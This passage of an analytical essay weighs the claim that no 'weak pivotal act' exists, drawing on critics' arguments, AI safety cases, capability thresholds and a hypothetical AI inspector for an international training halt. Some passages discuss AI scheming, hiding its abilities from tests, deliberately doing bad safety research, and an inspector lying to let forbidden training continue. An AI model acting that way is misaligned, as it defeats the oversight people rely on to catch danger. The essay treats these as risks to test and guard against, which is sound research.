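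Barnett and colleagues think weaker AIs can serve as an early test, like throwing a parachute out with a sandbag attached before jumping with it. They expect AIs to pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they are hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect developers to find and fix problems during it. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that an AI can have plans, unlike a sandbag. An AI that can't win may behave quite differently from one that can, so passing the earlier test might reveal little about how a stronger AI would behave. The strength of this objection depends on how well AIs conceal their goals, and it is weakest if their attempts are clumsy enough for developers to notice.

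The claim that no weak pivotal act exists is much safer to test. If an AI really is harmless, people can try to save the world with it and lose only time and money if they fail. If they succeed, they will have refuted Yudkowsky's claim. The test is dangerous only if they are wrong that the AI is harmless.

Confirming that the act had succeeded would also take time. Yudkowsky's deadlines run from six months to three years, and if the world survived to the end of that period, a sceptic could say it had never been in danger. Inspectors could count the AI projects the act had stopped, but they couldn't observe the disaster one of them would have caused.

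## Does the definition unfairly exclude gradual and shared contributions?

A definition can be unfair even if nobody changed it to get rid of counterexamples. If "pivotal" excludes the ways a safe AI would most likely help, it is no surprise that nobody can find a safe AI that does anything pivotal.

Kulveit comes closest to making this charge. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he complains that the definition keeps people from considering, for example, a process with an 80% chance of getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. He says it also keeps them from asking which small shifts would together change the outcome. A harmless AI would probably help in these ways, by finding bugs, checking experiments and drafting agreements, each of which would be one contribution among thousands.

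### Truckers and arms races

Arbital explains why it guards the word by imagining a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". Researchers are then tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one about self-driving lorries that put truckers out of work, or one about who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. If the funder objects that neither problem threatens humanity, the first researcher can reply that unemployment slows economic growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostile countries will find it harder to prevent an AI arms race.

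Every step of this might be true, but people can make a similar argument for almost anything. Arbital's examples are that Google Maps might help alignment researchers drive to work faster, and that a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it might be useful for bashing a hostile superintelligence's casing. If "pivotal" covered everything that might have some effect on humanity's future, it wouldn't help the funder choose between applications.

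Arbital calls this a bait and switch, in which the danger of extinction is used to attract funding for an easier problem whose solution would be one small input into something huge, such as world economic growth or friendship between nations. The funder then pays for ordinary research that universities would have done anyway. Arbital concedes that nobody would need to argue about what counts as pivotal if they could reliably measure how much each project improved the long-run future, but considers this unlikely.

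This is a good reason for a funder to define the term narrowly, but a weaker reason to think that small contributions can't save the world. A campaigner with one free evening may be right that knocking on doors in one street won't decide the election, but parties still win elections by canvassing many streets.

The definition is also less strict than Kulveit suggests. Arbital dismisses the theorem-proving machine partly because it would probably make little difference compared with everything else that advances mathematics. This is an estimate of the effect's size, which could be wrong. An AI that did half of the world's alignment research would also be one input among many, but its effect might well be big enough to count.

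### Red aces and black aces

Arbital uses a deck of cards to illustrate how big the effect has to be. Most cards stand for ordinary AIs, such as chess programs and stock-market traders, and a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. The dealer keeps turning over cards until an ace appears or some other card stops the game, so a black ace can still come up later even if the next ten cards will probably be harmless.

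A card that raised the proportion of red aces in the rest of the deck from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though the game would go on. A card that made the dealer 1% slower would not be pivotal. Arbital describes a card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% as "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

The fifty researchers whom an AI copies into computers are meant to be a card of the first kind. At ten thousand times normal speed, each copy gets through about 27 years of thinking in a day. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they have almost unlimited time to check their work, whereas before being copied the researchers were racing the rest of the world at equal speed. The AI has also produced the only uploaded researchers in existence, so its contribution isn't just one small part of a large total.

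A pivotal act in Arbital's sense therefore doesn't have to solve the whole problem or be certain to work. Kulveit's complaint applies more strongly to the stricter standard in *AGI Ruin*, which excludes an act that only improves the odds.

Arbital doesn't say what to call a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 60%, or to 70%. This vagueness is harmless, because most useful words have borderline cases. More importantly, many small improvements can add up to a large one. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% changes the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, which multiplies them by 81. Raising it from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by about 1.04. About 110 improvements that each multiplied the odds by this smaller amount would have the same effect as the single pivotal card.

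Not every small gain adds up like this. Sixty-nine cards that each slowed the dealer by 1% would halve the speed of the game, but the next ace would be just as likely to be black. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* similarly objects to calling anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades a pivotal act. A commenter replied that a delay can count if people have a way of using it. If a second plan is sure to work as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI, six years is enough.

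Accepting this reply means conceding a lot to Kulveit. The delay is useless without the second plan, which fails without the delay, so they are pivotal only together. If two contributions can combine in this way, nothing in the definition rules out two thousand doing so.

Judging contributions one at a time can even make all of them look worthless. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe, and recommends "defense in depth", also known as the Swiss cheese approach. Developers layer several imperfect protections, like slices of cheese, and hope that the holes don't line up.

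Suppose each of five defensive layers independently lets through one attack in five. Together they let through one attack in 3,125, while any four of them would let through one in 625. Adding the fifth layer therefore reduces the chance that an attack succeeds by about an eighth of a percentage point, which is too little to be pivotal. The same is true of every layer, but if a funder rejected all five for this reason, every attack would succeed.

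The first layer, on its own, would have reduced the chance from 100% to 20%. So the same layer can seem pivotal or not, depending on what is already in place. But this assumes the layers are independent, which is a large assumption because a clever AI would look for a way through all five at once.

### One actor or many

Critch accepts that the world needs a decisive change, but he doesn't think a single actor should bring it about. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he calls the change a "pivotal outcome". If one institution imposed his "AI immune system" on the world, it would be carrying out a pivotal act, but if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of the same system, they would be taking part in a "pivotal process".

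He has two main worries about single actors. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone else's GPUs would frighten its rivals, who might rush to carry out some drastic act first. It would also need employees willing to destroy other companies' property and ignore national borders, and its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them would leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company. A shared process could go ahead piece by piece, without anyone setting out to change the whole world alone.

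These are reasons to prefer a process if one is available. Critch admits that getting a result is usually harder when many actors have to cooperate, and he doesn't predict that they will succeed or say that the AIs involved would be weak. But he believes both that there are no weak pivotal acts and that a process might do what no single act should. These beliefs are consistent, because many contributions can together achieve what none of them could alone.

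Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, replied that he was glad to see people discussing processes, and that humanity should obviously choose one if it turned out to be the best option. But he opposed limiting the search to processes. He guessed that something more local and more like an act would be necessary, and he didn't want to rule out any options when there might be so few. He also worried that flaws would be harder to see in a plan with many steps and participants, and that committees would slow down projects that might otherwise have worked.

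Bensinger pointed out that "safer" can mean "less likely to cause a disaster" or "less likely to be followed by one". Early in the Covid pandemic, American regulators stopped laboratories from using their own tests. This reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but in his view the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to do anything drastic may hurt nobody and still leave the world exposed to a disaster caused by a careless competitor. This is a good answer to someone who prefers processes only because no participant has to do anything frightening, but it doesn't show that processes fail.

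Kulveit and Bensinger each thought the other's favoured solution was unlikely, but neither treated it as a contradiction in terms. Later in the discussion, Kulveit put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2–5%. Bensinger gave the same range for the chance that, if anything saved the future, it would be a process.

### Should people stop using the term?

Kulveit would like people to drop the term "pivotal act" altogether. Commenting on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, he argues that it creates an artificial gap in a continuous range of actions and encourages people to think up heroic plans. He compares AI to nuclear power. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everybody and shutting down the reactor safely, but nobody makes power stations safe this way. Engineers intervene at many points and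 add layers of defence so that one failure doesn't lead to others. Kulveit thinks most safety comes from elsewhere than heroes, though he doesn't deny that they sometimes make a big difference.

He also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the last three billion years.

Bensinger was not persuaded, because he believes that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a wonderful future without major, deliberate events. He argued that a rule of thumb about complex systems can't show whether AGI is an exception, and that if it is, people who rely on the rule will die. He also thought the lack of past examples was weak evidence, because nothing like AGI has existed before. In his view, vague long-term plans seem easier than burning all GPUs only because nobody has had to spell them out.

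Kulveit answered that Bensinger was conflating the claim that there are no smooth paths to safety with the claim that there are some, but people won't follow one without a lot of deliberate effort. He found the first claim highly implausible and the second plausible. The distinction matters because the dangers Bensinger describes mainly support the second claim. They show that people have to act, but not that they have to do it all at once. Kulveit suggested, for example, that developers will increasingly want to align their systems because aligned systems work better, though he didn't claim that this would be enough.

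He also noticed that one sharp division tends to lead to more, until almost everything that was a matter of degree is treated as a yes-or-no question. People first divide actions into pivotal ones and the rest. They then divide AIs into strong ones, which can perform pivotal acts, and weak ones, which can't. Finally, they divide the tools for understanding AIs into those that work on weak systems and those that would work on strong ones.

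The strongest objection to the word "pivotal" is that it excludes gradual and shared contributions. If every contribution either saves the world or counts for nothing, a weak AI contributes nothing, and so do a thousand weak AIs. If a weak AI can instead improve humanity's chances by half a percentage point, it matters how many others could do the same.

Some readers disliked the term for other reasons. One stopped reading the Arbital page partway through because its rules about misuse of the term seemed to come from about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office, although the page presented them as a whole field's usage. Another thought "pivotal act" was likely to cause trouble because it sounds like something a journalist would make up and then exaggerate. This reader suggested, not very seriously, replacing it with "gigayear benefit", which nobody would be tempted to borrow.

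The post's author told Kulveit that people who don't want to think in terms of pivotal acts should stop using the term rather than weaken its definition. That seems right, because calling bug reports pivotal wouldn't make them prevent more disasters.

An alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin*, and who is closer to Yudkowsky than to Christiano on many questions, prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act". The term leaves open what form the defence would take and is less likely to start a political argument. A defence system can also have thousands of parts and take years to build, which is hard to say of an act. But the researcher thinks such a system would need an aligned AI capable enough to run it. The new term avoids ruling out gradual contributions in advance, but it doesn't show that weak AIs could make them.

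### A thousand cuts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes in more detail how small contributions might add up. He wants AIs to strengthen what he calls "security factors": people's ability to develop more capable AI safely, to judge how risky the next step is, and to hold back when they need to.

Carlsmith's previous essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered with toxic slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a weak torch to find the slime and a heat lamp that can melt it harmlessly, and they must be willing to stand still until the lamp has done its work. Neither a brighter torch nor more patience would be enough to get them through the cave, but the torch, the lamp and their patience each make the others more useful.

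AIs could help with all three factors. They already label parts of neural networks and look for signs of cheating in other AIs' reasoning. In future, they might make most of the world's software much harder to hack, watch for rogue AIs, speed up vaccine production, forecast risks, or help rival countries find an agreement that each side could verify. Carlsmith calls the combined effect a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", because no single contribution has to be dramatic. He takes the idea from Christiano, who wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for the risk to fall greatly.

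Whether the cuts are enough depends on which of two feedback loops is faster. In one, capable AIs help developers build more capable AIs. In the other, safe AIs help people make more capable AIs safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best AIs are at 30 on a scale of capability and improve by 5 points a year, and that people can safely handle anything up to 40. If that limit stays fixed, the best AIs reach it in two years. If AI helps people raise the limit by 4 points a year, the best AIs take ten years to reach it. If AI helps people raise it by 6, the best AIs never reach it. The difference between 4 and 6 might consist of ten thousand separate experiments, bug fixes and inspections, none of which would look pivotal.

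Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AIs can radically improve the security factors but can't overpower humanity. This resembles the gap between the usefulness threshold and the danger threshold, except that an AI can be in it without being able to carry out a pivotal act. Suppose that AIs become dangerous at a capability level of 40 and capable of a pivotal act at 60, but that large numbers of them could transform safety research starting at 30. There would then be no weak pivotal acts, as Yudkowsky says, but AIs between 30 and 40 might still save the world.

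Carlsmith's proposal is a hope and a research programme, and he says it isn't clear that there will be a sweet spot. AIs might become dangerous before they are useful enough, or improve too fast for people to have time to benefit. Misaligned AIs might deliberately do bad safety research while doing good work on everything else. AIs might also learn to speed up the development of more capable AI long before they can do much for safety. In *Paths and waystations*, Carlsmith admits that if governments could already pause AI and lack only the political will, it isn't obvious how much AI labour would help them.

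### From no single act to no combination

Someone who wants to use Yudkowsky's claim against Carlsmith might argue as follows:

1. No act that a harmless AI could perform is pivotal.
2. So harmless AIs can't end the danger, however many of them people use.

Even if no single act by a harmless AI is pivotal, it doesn't follow that the combined contributions of harmless AIs will fall short. A house keeps out the rain although no single brick does. The argument needs a further premise, that whatever harmless AIs contribute will never add up to enough. This premise isn't part of the meaning of "pivotal", so its defenders have to give reasons for it.

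One reason is that a single careless developer may be enough to destroy the world. Take Kulveit's imaginary process and suppose that it wins over a fifth of the remaining developers every year. After ten years, 89% of developers take safety seriously. In most industries this would be a triumph, but here the other 11% might kill everyone. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a similar objection to his simple model, which shows how safe one developer is when everyone's survival depends on all of them. (Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned this complication in the earlier essay and left it out to keep things simple.)

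Bensinger thinks the problem will get worse. AGI is software, which is easy to copy, and he expects people will eventually be able to train a dangerous one on a home computer unless somebody prevents it. If he is right, gradual improvements at the leading laboratories won't be enough, and something will also have to stop everybody else. One of his critics replied that governments and large companies would still be far ahead of individuals and could contain a home-made AGI by exposing its plans and denying it resources, much as the police deal with criminals they failed to deter. So whether the last 11% are fatal depends on how well the other 89% can defend themselves, and harmless AIs might help with that.

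Another reason is lack of time. Bensinger expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years after someone learns how to build one, and he expects cautious projects to be slower than reckless ones. If he is right, contributions that would take twenty years to add up to safety would come too late. This worry is serious, but it would be much less serious if AI progress slowed down or governments delayed it.

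The contributions might also fail to fit together. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* argues that many vague plans sound helpful but wouldn't get humanity out of danger even if people carried out all of them. For example, if every harmless AI helps to detect misaligned systems and none helps to fix them, adding more AIs will only produce more warnings. Examining the particular plans would show what is missing. Carlsmith's list at least covers several different jobs.

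Finally, a large enough group of AIs might be dangerous even if each is too weak to do harm alone. In that case, their combined work could be pivotal, but the AIs' individual weakness wouldn't make it safe.

Yudkowsky could avoid the need for a separate premise by counting Carlsmith's whole programme as one very large act. MIRI's later wording, "pivotal weak use", makes this reading fairly natural. The claim that there are no weak pivotal acts would then directly deny that harmless AIs could save the world together. But nobody could then dismiss a proposal just because it was one small input among many. They would have to consider it along with everything else harmless AIs might do. The search for weak pivotal acts mostly looked at one idea at a time, so it would be even weaker evidence that none exists.

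## What would count as a counterexample?

A defender of *AGI Ruin* asked critics to name an act that AI could perform before it became dangerous. Critics had to believe the act was reasonably likely to work, but they didn't have to prove it would. Everyone could then see whether they disagreed about how useful the act was, how dangerous the AI was, or both.

Even an uncertain example would limit confidence in the claim. Someone who gives one act a 30% chance of being a weak pivotal act can't be more than 70% sure that none exists. If ten independent candidates each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one was a weak pivotal act would be about 65%.

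But naming an example only shows where people disagree. If one person thinks an AI is too dangerous to use and another doesn't, they need a way to find out who is right before anybody uses it. The suggestion also leaves out the condition that people can't already perform the act without AI.

Nobody seems to have published tests for the three conditions or offered a bounty for a weak pivotal act, and it is unclear whether any forecasting site has hosted a question about one. LessWrong's *Pivotal acts* page collects posts on the subject, including several that each propose a single candidate, such as bacteria that decompose metal. Any tests therefore have to be built from work done for other purposes, mainly on AI safety cases and draft treaties, and neither Yudkowsky nor his critics have agreed to them.

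### Proving that an AI is weak

Companies that run railways or nuclear power stations often have to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument that AI developers could use. An *inability* argument is that an AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. A *control* argument is that it couldn't cause one with the restrictions in place. A *trustworthiness* argument is that it could cause one but wouldn't. A *deference* argument relies on assurances from other AIs that people have reason to trust.

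A safe AI counts as weak only if it is safe for the same reason as a sponge, which lacks the ability to do harm. An AI may also be safe because it is locked in a box or because it behaves well, but neither would make it weak.

An inability argument starts with a red team (people whose job is to think like attackers) listing the ways the AI or its users could cause a catastrophe. Testing directly whether an AI can develop a biological weapon would be reckless, so the team chooses a safer "proxy task" that the AI should be able to do if it can do the real thing, such as answering questions about weapons development. The developers then train the AI on human demonstrations of the task, in case it is hiding its abilities or needs only a little help. If it still fails, they infer that it couldn't develop the weapon either. They must also argue that the AI won't learn to do so later, and that the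 red team hasn't missed a method that somebody else would find.

According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers can use such tests to estimate how likely an AI is to cause an unacceptable outcome *if* it is scheming (secretly pursuing goals its makers didn't intend). This is close to what Yudkowsky means by "passively safe". The estimate also doesn't depend on how much good the AI could do, so people can measure weakness without first asking whether the AI could save the world.

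They would still have to agree on how low the probability should be. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example, which is hard to establish by testing. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts to cause a simulated disaster and all of them fail, the team can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. It would need about 3,000 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and a clever AI might still think of something better than anything the team tried.

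Yudkowsky holds powerful AI to a much lower safety standard. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. It would be inconsistent to accept that and reject a weak AI because of a 1% risk, provided that its 99% chance of being safe really was due to its weakness.

The size of the catastrophe also matters. Clymer and colleagues suggest a threshold of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, whereas Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with the death of everyone. An AI that could help someone shut down a hospital network might be too dangerous by the first standard but not by the second. The test also has to specify how many copies of the AI will run.

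Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument about cyberattacks. In one part, a developer has to show that the AI doesn't enable a technically skilled amateur to find and exploit weaknesses in essential infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. Like Yudkowsky, they want the AI to be safe without any safeguards. But they admit that nobody can foresee every new kind of attack, so they want the developer to watch for new ones after release and respond to them. The part of the argument that deals with new attacks therefore relies on people staying alert, as they must with Yudkowsky's nuclear core but not with a sponge.

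An argument labeled "inability" can also depend on the system's refusals. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the sample claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", which is about as strict as Yudkowsky could want. But the same example mentions training that makes the system refuse forbidden instructions. A system that refuses may still be able to cause harm, just as a locksmith who refuses to burgle houses can still open the doors. An inability argument that depends on refusals therefore shouldn't count as evidence of passive safety.

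### Thresholds that trigger precautions

The leading developers already publish capability thresholds, but these may change too much to serve as a cut-off for weakness. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic specified in the first version of its policy which protections it needed at each level of capability, and promised to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that July, has main sections on a safety roadmap and risk reports, and its notes on the old levels are in an appendix.

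OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model needs stronger safeguards.

Developers can use these thresholds to decide when to take more precautions, but not to determine whether an AI is passively safe. An AI below all of them may still be dangerous in a way nobody has thought of, and one that crosses a threshold, for example by being able to break into many computers, may still be unable to kill everyone.

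Developers have largely stopped arguing that their strongest models are safe because they are too weak to cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of sandboxing, monitoring and alignment, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm. Clymer and colleagues expected this change. They rate inability arguments as strong but hard to extend to very capable AIs, because an AI that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Anyone looking for a weak pivotal act would probably do better to start with narrower systems.

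A single score would be a simpler test of whether an AI is weak. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published. Even if they could, a low score wouldn't show that an AI was harmless.

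### Buying time or lowering the risk

The second condition needs a measure of success. *AGI Ruin* uses periods of six months to three years. People can check whether that much time has passed, but a delay can last that long and still do little good.

Suppose there is a 20% chance every year that somebody builds an AI that destroys the world, which makes the ten-year risk about 89%. An act that stopped every dangerous project for three years and then had no further effect would meet all of Yudkowsky's deadlines, yet it would lower the ten-year risk only to about 79%. If people used the three years to make AI safer, so that the annual risk afterwards was 10%, the ten-year risk would be about 52%.

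Suppose another act isn't certain to stop anyone but immediately reduces the annual risk from 20% to 8%. The ten-year risk would fall to about 57%. This act is much better than the three-year stop that nobody used, but anyone who insisted on a guaranteed delay would have to reject it.

A fall in the probability of catastrophe is therefore a better measure of what matters, though the fall has to be relative. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If a pivotal act had to lower the probability by fifty percentage points, those experts would have to agree that there are no weak pivotal acts, or pivotal acts of any other kind, because you can't take fifty from ten. The claim would then be empty for them. Requiring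 the act to halve the risk avoids this problem, since it works equally well for someone who starts at 10% and someone who starts at 99%. (Arbital's example of a pivotal card is much more demanding.)

The risk should also include catastrophes that AI doesn't cause. A nuclear war that destroyed every chip factory might halve the risk from AI, but it shouldn't count as pivotal in Arbital's sense.

Before anyone tried the act, forecasters could estimate the risk with and without it. They would disagree, and nobody could observe afterwards how large the risk had been. So it would make sense to use the risk to decide whether a candidate qualifies, and a delay or some other visible result to check whether it is working.

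### What people can't do now

If the word "now" in point 7 is read literally, no weak pivotal act could ever refute the claim by actually happening. Suppose somebody builds a harmless AI next year and realises that it can stop every dangerous project. People could then "just go do that right now", so the third condition would disqualify the act as soon as it became possible. Yudkowsky surely doesn't intend this, since he wants to know what AI could add, so the act should be compared with what people could do without the new AI.

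It is less clear how much the AI has to add. Point 7 describes an AI that does things people couldn't have worked out, which suggests it must make the act possible, not just quicker. But an AI that is only faster or cheaper should count too, if people would otherwise miss the deadline or run out of money. A fair test would be whether people with a realistic budget would have less than, say, a 10% chance of finishing in time without the AI.

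People may also be able to do something but refuse. In point 7, Yudkowsky counts other people's opposition as a reason why we "can't" solve the problem now, which supports his critics. In that sense of "can't", a harmless AI that removed people's reason for refusing would be doing something that they couldn't do without it.

### An inspector for a training halt

One example of how much depends on these choices is a limited AI that helps to verify an international halt to large training runs. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted an agreement for such a halt, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model.

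To enforce this, governments would track down AI chips and move any large group of them into a monitored building. The limit outside such buildings would be the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations.

That is reassuringly slow, but better algorithms would shorten the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After three years at that rate, the same sixteen chips could get the same result in about four weeks. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms.

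Other people have made similar proposals. *New AI safety treaty paper out* reviews those published since 2023 and suggests its own computing threshold, above which developers would need rigorous oversight. The campaign group PauseAI wants a global treaty because it doesn't expect countries to risk their competitive advantage by pausing for long while others carry on.

Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors, intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The draft agreement also notes the risk that inspections might leak sensitive information.

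A hypothetical AI inspector, which isn't part of MIRI's proposal, could read all the code and records in a monitored data centre, report only "permitted" or "look closer", and then have its memory wiped. Both countries could let it read secrets that they would never show to each other's inspectors.

**Is it weak?** That depends on what the inspector has to recognise. A program needs no dangerous abilities to tell from power use and data traffic whether chips are training a model or just running one, and it would probably pass even a strict inability test. But the inspector might also have to spot a new training method disguised as weather forecasting. It would then need to understand AI research very well, and might be able to help build an AI smarter than itself, which is one of the dangers Yudkowsky lists in point 3. This second job could be the more valuable one, because better algorithms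 would make small, hidden groups of chips dangerous.

A misaligned inspector could also lie and let a forbidden project continue. Clymer and colleagues count an AI as causing a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without its direct involvement. By that definition, the lying inspector isn't the cause if, without it, there would have been no halt and somebody would probably have destroyed the world anyway. This is a weak excuse, because the inspector still helped the project, and governments might have spied on each other more if they hadn't trusted it. A better safeguard is to plant fake violations, as airports hide fake bombs in luggage to test their staff. A weak AI might be unable to tell the fakes from real violations, in which case it would have to miss some fakes too in order to let real violations through.

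**Is it pivotal?** Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. An American pause might therefore be enough for the shortest of Yudkowsky's deadlines, but the longest would require something close to a worldwide halt. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft agreement, argues that not every country would have to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter other countries from continuing development and detect those that did.

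These figures are for the halt as a whole, but the inspector should be credited only with the difference it makes. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a working halt and 10% with one, and that governments have a 5% chance of achieving a working halt without the inspector. The overall risk is then 48%. If the inspector raises their chance to 60%, the risk falls to 26%, slightly more than half of 48%. If it raises their chance to 70%, the risk falls to 22%, and the inspector passes.

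If governments already had a 50% chance without the inspector, the risk would start at 30%, and raising their chance to 70% would lower it only to 22%, so the inspector would not count as a counterexample. Measuring an AI's contribution this way covers most of what the third condition requires, since an AI can't make much difference to something people would probably have managed on their own.

**Could people do it without the inspector?** Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they think the political will is missing. If they are right, the inspector fails any test that requires AI to make the halt technically possible.

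It may fail the more generous test too. Governments that aren't worried about AI won't agree to stop just because they're offered a better inspector. But some of the opposition to stopping comes from mistrust. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A reliable inspector would weaken that reason but not his others, which are that AI has great benefits and that he thinks people can build it safely.

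| Condition | Version of the test | Verdict on the AI inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Safe through weakness | Can't kill everyone; only checks how people use chips | Probably passes |
| Safe through weakness | Can't kill everyone; must also recognise new AI research | Doubtful |
| Pivotal | Six months' delay | Passes if a halt depends on it, though an American pause might do as much |
| Pivotal | Three years' delay | Passes only if the halt reaches well beyond the United States and China |
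| Pivotal | Halves the risk | Passes only if it makes a working halt far more likely |
| Not doable now | AI must make the halt technically possible | Fails, if MIRI is right |
| Not doable now | People wouldn't manage it in time without the AI | Passes if mistrust is the main obstacle |

Governments might also agree to a halt without any such inspector. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, by the end of November 2026 Amodei wanted the American government to have the power to stop AI development temporarily. Two members of Congress were also promoting a bill to ban superintelligence by then.

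Neither a halt that people verified themselves nor successful talks between laboratory leaders would be a counterexample, and it is fair to exclude them. A doctor who says that no herbal tea cures pneumonia is still right even though antibiotics do. But it would be unfair to exclude the halt and then conclude that somebody has to build a dangerous AI to save the world. If people can stop every dangerous project themselves, the claim in point 7 may still be true, but the claim in point 6 that a developer must use a powerful AGI to stop them is false. The website for Yudkowsky's book with Soares includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* for governments to carry out, so he now seems to be looking for a solution of this kind.

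### Judges who don't know the plan

Neither the person who proposes a candidate nor Yudkowsky should apply the tests alone. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators review a "risk case" alongside every safety case, so that someone argues that the AI is dangerous while its developer argues that it is safe. Judges whom both sides had accepted in advance could hear similar arguments for and against a proposed weak pivotal act.

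The judges would need different skills for each condition. To assess weakness, they would need the AI itself and permission to retrain it, because a developer's own test results aren't enough. Anthropic's policy already covers how to choose outside reviewers and what access to give them. Forecasters could estimate the fall in risk. People who have negotiated arms treaties would be the best judges of what governments could manage without the inspector.

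The people judging whether an AI is weak should know what it can do, what equipment it will have and how many copies will run, but not how it is supposed to save the world. This would directly test the charge that Yudkowsky's side calls an AI dangerous just because it could be pivotal. The critics would have a good case if the judges called an AI harmless and changed their minds only when they heard the plan. If the judges called it dangerous before hearing the plan, they must have had some other reason. The test would be imperfect, since a clever judge might guess the plan from the equipment.

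Everyone would also have to agree on the tests before anyone named a candidate. Otherwise, as the table shows, a hostile judge who had already heard about the inspector could reject it by asking for three years, a friendly one could accept it by asking for six months, and either requirement could sound reasonable.

Organisers of prizes face the same problem. The research group Rethink Priorities describes inducement prizes, which reward people for reaching a goal that the organisers define in advance. The Google Lunar X Prize, for example, offered millions of dollars to a privately funded team that could land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. Nobody had done this when the prize expired in 2018, but the conditions for winning were clear.

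AI developers have been less consistent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after one of its models came close to a critical threshold. Anthropic revised one of its own thresholds that May. Both companies may have had good reasons, because people learn more about a danger as they get closer to it. But a judge who changed the standard halfway through a trial would closely resemble Flew's Scotsman.

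Judges should still be able to correct a bad test, but a fair rule would apply any change only to later candidates and keep the verdict under the old test on the record. If the inspector passed and the judges then made the tests stricter, readers could decide for themselves whether the judges had learned something about AI or just disliked the result.

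## What can the record of AI systems so far tell us?

Nobody has yet submitted a candidate weak pivotal act to such judges, but AI has become more useful and more dangerous. If Yudkowsky's claim is about the world rather than true by definition, the order in which AI systems gain abilities should be evidence for or against it.

A result favours one side only if that side had more reason to expect it. If two forecasters both predict rain and it rains, we don't learn which of them is better. Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics seem to have published forecasts of the most informative recent results, so anyone comparing the two views has to reconstruct their predictions from their earlier writing. Here a *defender* is someone who expects AI to become dangerous before it can do anything pivotal, and a *critic* is someone who thinks AI may be able to do something pivotal before it becomes dangerous.

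### Curing ten faults

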